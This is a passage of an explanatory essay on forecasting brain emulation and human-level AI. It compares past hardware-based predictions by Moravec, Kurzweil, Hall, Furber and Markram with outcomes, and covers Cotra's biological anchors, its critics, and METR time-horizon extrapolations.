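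If such discoveries raised the requirement tenfold every ten years, they would offset more than half of the hardware trend, and the date for simulating the electrophysiological brain would move from 2058 to about 2102. If they raised it as fast as hardware improved, the date would never get closer. Discoveries are more likely to come in jumps than at a steady rate, so a forecaster can't simply extrapolate them.

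Published requirements vary even for the same kind of simulation. For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues give about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in their full report and 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in the online summary. This difference shifts the forecast date by 10 to 17 years.

### Why the hardware date is only the earliest date

A simulation also needs advances in neuroscience and scanning, which may come after the hardware is fast enough. In the main version of Sandberg's model, hardware arrives last in 56% of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. A forecast based only on hardware would therefore be too early in more than 40% of the successful scenarios. With Nordhaus's data, it would be too early in about two-thirds of them.

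Hardware fast enough to simulate the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* has been available for a generation, but there is still no complete model of the worm. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, and the worm has about 300. This is plausible for the simplest models, since 302 integrate-and-fire neurons need only about 1.5 million FLOP/s. But the claim conflicts with Schons's own figure of one to ten million operations a second per neuron, which implies that chips couldn't run the worm's neurons until around 2000.

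Schons says the central difficulty is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters. The 2025 report he co-wrote calls the lack of data a more fundamental limitation than hardware.

The date formula also works for data. Schons describes electrodes of the 1980s that sampled about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Microscopes now record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. That is an increase of 4.3 factors of ten in about 40 years, or tenfold every 9.3 years. The full report estimates a hundredfold increase since 2008, or tenfold every 8.5 years.

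Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 1.7 × 10¹³ measurements a second, 5.9 orders of magnitude more than is possible today. If recording keeps improving at these rates, that would be possible between 2076 and 2081 for a human brain and around 2051 for a mouse brain. A $1 billion computer would be able to run a spiking model of the human brain around 2030, about 45 to 50 years before the human recordings were possible.

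Even those dates may be too optimistic, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose instead to study small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then to infer the behaviour of human neurons from scans of dead tissue. If that works, nobody will need the full recording, and the data could be available much earlier. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

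Scanning has improved less regularly than chips. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain's wiring would take up to 17 years, and that paying people to check the computer's tracing of neurons would cost $7 to $21 billion. Google Research has since released a tracing program that cuts the checking about 80-fold, and Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million. A tenfold time fitted to scanning costs in 2023 would not have predicted this change.

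Schons guesses that a human brain emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He means a generic brain built from many people's data, without any one person's memories. A tenth of a $10 billion budget would buy enough computing for a spiking brain by about 2030, so nearly all of the wait in his forecast is for data and methods. He expects AI to speed up parts of the work but doubts that it can shorten the whole process as much, because chemical preparation and tissue handling take a minimum amount of time however good the software is.

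Fitting the model also takes computing power that the usual requirement leaves out. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate only the computing power needed to run an emulation, because the amount needed to fit one varies too much to generalise. Suppose a search for the right parameters has to try a million versions of a brain model, each for 100 simulated seconds. On a machine that runs the model in real time, this would take more than three years. To finish in a month, the project would need about 40 such machines, and on a fixed budget it would have to wait another 9 or 14 years to afford them.

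Experiments on small animals could establish how much detail a simulation needs, which would narrow the range of requirements used in the formula. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that such a project, on animals with fewer than a million neurons, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The project would also show how much a model improves with more data.

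The amount of warning would also depend on which of the three arrives last. If hardware is last, Sandberg expects emulations of smaller animals to appear first and human brains to follow as computers improve. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period of no apparent progress. Computers would have kept improving in the meantime, so the first successful project might be able to run thousands of copies at once, or one copy much faster than real time.

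## Forecasts made this way and how they fared

Since the 1970s, engineers have used hardware trends to predict when humanlike machines will arrive, and several of the predicted dates have passed. They mix up three events: computers become fast enough, somebody simulates a brain, and a machine performs as well as a person. Several forecasters were right about computer speeds, but neither of the other two events happened when computers reached those speeds.

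### Moravec's three requirements

Hans Moravec made some of the best-known early forecasts, and he twice raised his requirement tenfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits in the early 1970s and estimating that matching the brain would take about 10¹² operations a second. AI researchers' computers then did about 10⁶, which his adviser John McCarthy thought was enough, with only theory missing. Transistors were getting 100 times cheaper every decade. Moravec reckoned that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million single-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars, but nobody tried it. By the end of the 1970s, he expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹² in about 20 years if somebody put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. Sandia, a weapons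 laboratory, had such a machine by 1997, though not for AI.

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations a second. He expected this much computing power to cost $10 million in a supercomputer before 2010 and $1,000 in a personal computer by 2030. The supercomputer came sooner than that, in 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10¹³ operations a second.

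The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky counts this forecast as a failure. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as a dialogue, has Moravec predicting "strong AI", a machine as generally capable as a person, for about 2010. But in his book, Moravec gave 2010 as the date for the hardware. He expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty years, or by 2038, so that part of the forecast isn't due yet.

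Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up by volume instead and got 10¹⁴ instructions a second, which he expected home computers to reach before 2030. He thought computer performance was already doubling every year. At that rate, the 5 × 10⁸ instructions a second that individual AI programs had in 1998 would reach 10¹⁴ in about 2016. His date implies a rate closer to a doubling every 18 months, which he gives as the rate for the 1980s.

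The forecast based on the slower rate has been fairly accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a home graphics card released in 2025 at a list price of $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 32 bits, so $1,000 buys about half of Moravec's requirement. This counts one FLOP as one of Moravec's instructions and excludes the cost of the rest of the computer. At 16 bits, $1,000 already buys enough computing power to meet the requirement.

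Moravec forecast when computers would perform as well as people, not when they could simulate a brain. His figure allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He expected computers to match people at even their best skills, such as movement and social interaction, within half a century, or by about 2048.

Moravec was wrong about the economics. He thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to do one person's work, so AI would have to wait until a machine's computer cost about $1,000. Companies now spend billions of dollars on a single program because they can copy it for millions of users. Moravec did foresee the copying, and he described factories that would train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, or about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Colossus 2, the largest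 AI data centre, can do about 10²¹ operations a second at 16-bit precision.

### Kurzweil and Hall

Ray Kurzweil assumed a higher requirement and a faster trend. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and that a $1,000 computer would reach this speed in 2023. He expected a further ten-billionfold improvement by 2049, or tenfold every 2.6 years. In 2023 the fastest graphics card for home computers, Nvidia's RTX 4090, had a list price of $1,599 and did about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32 bits. That is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, about 1/400 of what he had forecast. At Epoch AI's current rate of improvement for AI chips, $1,000 would buy the forecast speed in about 2038.

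Kurzweil's lowest estimate for reproducing what brain regions do was 10¹⁴ calculations a second, and the hardware of 2023 fell short of that by only a factor of two.

J. Storrs Hall put these competing estimates on a scale of "human-equivalent processing power", or HEPP, in a 2007 book that he quotes in his article for the Foresight Institute. A computer's rating is its speed expressed as a power of ten, so a machine that does 10¹¹ operations a second rates 11. He set Marvin Minsky's requirement at 11, Moravec's at 13.5 (midway between the figures in his two books) and Kurzweil's at 16. The best personal computers of 2007 rated about 11, and Hall assumed that computers of the same price gain 2.5 points a decade, or tenfold every four years. Kurzweil's level is five points higher, so reaching it would take 20 years, until the late 2020s. Moravec's level would take ten years by the same arithmetic,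 though Hall forecast that a $1,000 machine would reach it around 2020.

Two years later, Hall thought he had been too cautious, because about $500 then bought a couple of teraflops (2 × 10¹² FLOP/s) of graphics processing. But reaching 10^13.5, or 3.2 × 10¹³, would have taken 16 times as much hardware, which would have cost about $8,000. His original date was better, since Nvidia released the RTX 3080 in September 2020, with 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32 bits for a list price of $699. Hardware costing $1,000 will probably not reach Kurzweil's level by the forecast date, because that amount still buys only about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, hardly more than in 2023.

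This does not settle who was right about the brain. Computers had reached the level Minsky estimated before Hall's book appeared, but nobody has shown a program running on a 2007 computer that performs like a person. Minsky could reply that the program was always the missing part.

### Furber and Markram

In *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (2004), the computer engineer Steve Furber forecast the cost of an actual brain simulation. He started from 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ inputs each, firing a few tens of times a second, and rounded this to 10¹⁶ signals a second. He allowed ten instructions for each signal, which gave 10¹⁷ instructions a second, but admitted that the processing power required "can only be guessed". He expected a $100 processor to do 10¹⁰ instructions a second within ten years, so the simulation would need ten million processors, costing $1 billion.

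The hardware forecast was close. Tianhe-2, the fastest listed supercomputer in 2014, cost a reported $390 million and ran at 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so $1 billion would have bought about 9 × 10¹⁶. But the simulation was not achieved. In 2018 Furber's group at Manchester completed SpiNNaker, a machine with a million processor cores designed to simulate up to a billion simple neurons, about 1% of the number in a human brain, in real time. Furber had listed other conditions besides hardware, including that researchers make a breakthrough in understanding how neurons encode information and that neurons not be much more complex than they appear.

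Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, made a bolder forecast. According to a 2008 article quoted in HypertWiki's *Virtual habitability*, an amateur's collection of such estimates, he expected to model a complete human brain on a single machine in "ten years or less" if computing kept improving exponentially. He said this would require 500 petabytes of data. *Virtual habitability* notes that the article doesn't explain whether this is storage or traffic, and that the article gives the brain a trillion synapses instead of a hundred trillion.

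The project's own website allows a better estimate. It said that a Blue Gene/L supercomputer with 8,000 to 12,000 processors might simulate 10,000 detailed neurons at close to real time. A brain has about ten million times as many neurons, and each of those processors peaked at 2.8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s:

10⁷ groups of neurons × 10⁴ processors × 2.8 × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

The website warned that the real figure would probably be higher. In 2018, when Markram's ten years ended, the fastest listed supercomputer, Summit, had a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second, roughly 1,400 times too slow for real time. Markram hadn't promised real time, so a slower simulation would have met his forecast. But if the 500 petabytes have to fit in memory, even LineShine, the fastest machine of 2026, has nearly 40 times too little.

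Nobody has simulated a human brain at the level of detail that Blue Brain used. The closest is the 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex, which has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. Markram's 2018 figure for tracking molecules, 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, is over a billion times the figure implied by his project's website for simulating detailed neurons.

| Forecast | Requirement (operations a second) | Hardware date | Hardware | Simulated human brain | Human-level performance |
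|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million, before 2010 | early, by 2004 | not forecast | forecast by 2038 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000, before 2030 | half of it by 2025, at 32 bits | not forecast | forecast by about 2048 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000, in 2023 | 400 times too slow | none | forecast for 2029 |
| Furber, 2004 | 10¹⁷ | $1 billion, around 2014 | about on time | 1% of the neurons, simplified | no date |
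| Hall, 2007 (Moravec's level) | 10^13.5 | $1,000, around 2020 | on time | not forecast | not reached in 2020 |
| Markram, 2008 | about 3 × 10²⁰ (implied) | one machine, by 2018 | 1,400 times too slow for real time | none at his level of detail | no date |

### What $1 million bought in 2019

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom projected that, on its fast trend, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019, enough by its printed figure to simulate a network of spiking neurons. Summit, the top supercomputer on the TOP500 list that year, reached 1.49 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on the 64-bit Linpack test and reportedly cost $200 million. At that price per FLOP/s, $1 million bought about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or about 1/1,300 of the projected amount.

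A factor of 100 arises because the roadmap mistakenly started with the full speed of Roadrunner, a $100 million machine. The remaining factor of 13 arises mainly because supercomputing got cheaper more slowly than the roadmap's rate of tenfold every 3.7 years.

AI chips do better because they use shorter numbers. Nvidia's DGX-2, a cabinet of 16 V100 processors, cost $399,000 and peaked at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Its recent successor, the DGX B200, costs about $500,000 and peaks at 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

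| What the price is based on | Precision | $1 million buys (FLOP/s) | Times too slow for 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2019 | 64-bit, measured | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 1,300 |
| El Capitan, 2024 | 64-bit, measured | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 340 |
| DGX-2, 2019 | 16-bit, peak | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 200 |
| DGX B200, 2025 | 16-bit, peak | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 28 |

So the forecast was wrong at either precision, and it would still be wrong today. At 64 bits, $1 million will buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s between 2041 and 2048 if performance per dollar grows tenfold every 5.8 to 8.7 years, the two rates used earlier to estimate dates. The roadmap's slow trend gave 2042.

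### From a brain's speed to the cost of training

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer could run a program as capable as a brain, while in 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked when somebody could afford to train one. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is about transformative AI (TAI), which it defines as AI with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, explains its steps.

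The main version starts from the brain's speed, which Carlsmith had just estimated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra's central figure for an AI model is ten times higher, 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. A language model would read three or four words in that time. She then assumes that the model has the same ratio of parameters (adjustable numbers) to FLOP per subjective second as current neural networks, which gives it about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Experiments with smaller networks show how many more training examples are needed as the number of parameters grows.

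The last input is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Guessing the next word gives an answer almost at once, but a business plan may take months to succeed or fail. If one example lasts 3 × 10⁴ subjective seconds, about nine hours, and training takes 10¹⁴ examples, the total is

10¹⁶ FLOP × 3 × 10⁴ seconds × 10¹⁴ examples = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

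This is the median for Cotra's medium horizon. The number of examples here is worked backwards from that median. Because nobody knew the right horizon, she used three ranges, which run from one second to a billion seconds (32 years). She added three other biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
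| Lifetime | training takes what a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds per example | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 1,000 to a million seconds per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | a million to a billion seconds per example | 10³⁷ | 20% |
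| Evolution | training takes what all nervous systems computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | all the anchors are too low | – | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and some depend heavily on judgement. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years does only 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this lifetime figure to 10²⁸, partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Some increase was clearly necessary, since Google trained its language model PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 without transforming the economy.

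The evolution anchor assumes that about 10²¹ animals are alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. If a worm does 10⁴ FLOP/s and evolution took a billion years, the total is about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. But simulating the worm *C. elegans* with the simplest common neuron model takes about 1.5 × 10⁶ FLOP/s, which would make the anchor 150 times higher. This forecast therefore also depends on how detailed a simulation needs to be, which is unknown.

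To get a date, Cotra combined three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. If algorithms also halve the computing needed every 2.5 years, the three trends together multiply effective computing power by about 2.5 each year, or by ten every 2.6 years.

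GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium horizon requires 11.5 more factors of ten, which at 2.6 years per factor would take about 30 years, until around 2050. The full model, which weights all the anchors and limits how far each trend can go, gave a 10% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

### Whether the brain is any guide

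Yudkowsky thinks the whole method is unsound. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available hardware. He compares their reasoning to forecasting AI from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently.

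One difference between brains and computers is that neurons are much slower than processors. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a person who recognises a face in half a second can't be using more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate 1,000 simultaneous operations by doing them one after another, but 1,000 slow processors often can't speed up a calculation whose steps depend on each other. A well-designed program might therefore need fewer operations than the brain does.

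Knowing more about how to do a task can greatly reduce the computing power it needs, as happened in chess. Moravec supported his estimate of the brain's computing power by citing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, which he equated with 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a grandmaster-level tournament on a mobile phone while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Better chess programming had cut the number of positions by a factor of 10,000 in twelve years. Anyone who had treated Deep Blue's speed as the requirement for championship chess would have predicted that phones would reach that level much later than they did.

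Cotra's report had partly anticipated this. It estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, so AI would arrive sooner if somebody found a cheaper route first. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, makes this point the centre of his defence in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He says that the method gives a rough upper limit on the date rather than pinpointing it. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that the method has most of the weaknesses he has heard people describe.

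This is a good answer to the comparison with 20 watts, but only if the expensive route works. If engineers had a design that was sure to become intelligent when given enough electricity, the price of electricity would limit how long they had to wait. Yudkowsky doubted that such a design existed. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT would probably work. AI systems have since gone well beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky. But developers have also changed their methods, for example by letting models reason at length before they answer, so the original design was never tested on its own.

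Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's median of 2050, published in 2020, fits the rule. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts don't fit it very well, and that readers of Cotra's report arrived at very different dates. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less.

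### What went wrong with the 2050 date

The most useful criticism was about the trend. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened, using John Crox's 2025 review of an updated version of her model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but algorithms improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they had assumed. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 150.

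Cotra had based her rate mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on a broad, poorly defined task. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

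Yudkowsky had given a reason to doubt the same number. If better algorithms halve the computing needed only every two to three years, he argued, programmers using 2006 techniques could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, with only 8 to 16 times its computing, which he found absurd.

Alexander calculated that effective computing (the amount of computing used, multiplied by the improvement in algorithms' efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Their rate is higher than the 2.5-fold calculated above, probably because Cotra thought spending would grow especially fast until 2025. Growth of 10.7-fold supplies about one factor of ten a year, so the 11.5 factors of ten missing under the medium horizon would take about 11 years, from 2020 to 2031. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's full model, he got 2030.

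The faster trend also makes the forecast date depend less on the estimate of the brain's computing power. A range of 13 orders of magnitude spreads the date over 33 years if computing grows tenfold every 2.6 years, but over only 13 years if it grows tenfold every year. Alexander finds that keeping only the anchor he considers most plausible, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the model's median. Forecasts for simulating a body can't use this faster trend, because much of it comes from better ways to train neural networks and from bigger budgets, and neither helps a fixed program calculate a liver's chemistry on a fixed budget.

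It is too early to take the new date as a sign that the method was mostly sound, as Alexander does. He is comparing the model with what forecasters now expect, and by his own account nobody has built human-level AI yet. If it arrives in 2030, the anchors might have been partly right, or their errors might have cancelled out. He says it is still hard to tell whether the anchors were good or lucky.

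### Forecasting from measured performance

In 2026 many AI forecasters start from what AI systems can do. The usual measure comes from METR, which tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the system completes half the time. For example, a system that completes most one-hour tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and few of the two-day tasks has a horizon of four hours.

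METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By May, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

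The date formula has the same form as the one for hardware:

date = today + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, it gives:

| Target horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
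| A working year (2,000 hours) | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |

This calculation doesn't use the brain's FLOP/s. METR measures AI performance directly, so it doesn't matter whether the brain does 10¹³ or 10²¹ operations a second, or whether an AI system uses them in the same way. Better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms all affect the trend, but the forecaster doesn't have to estimate them separately. The trend could still break if any of them slowed down.

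The forecaster instead has to know how good a system must be to count. The AI Futures Project has guessed that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start seriously speeding up its own development. Alexander doubts that a horizon of years is necessary, since people can usually split a long project into shorter ones. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from a working week to a working year in less than two years, which is much narrower than the ranges for a simulated brain.

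That comparison makes the method look better than it should, because a longer horizon may be the wrong target. A system that completes half of its month-long software tasks may be useless for work in which one failure ruins the result, and it may be unable to do physical tasks such as folding laundry. In 1998 Moravec predicted that locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction would be among the last human skills that computers matched, and METR's tasks hardly test them. Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on the world, so even a perfect record on tests wouldn't prove that a system met her definition.

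None of the AI systems in these measurements contains a simulated brain or body. Their artificial neurons mostly add up weighted numbers and apply a simple function, with no membranes, ion channels or blood supply. AI advanced from GPT-3 to systems that can do tasks that take people hours, while the best human-sized simulation of even simplified neurons still ran 120 times slower than real time. Even a correct forecast of human-level AI therefore gives no date for a simulated body.
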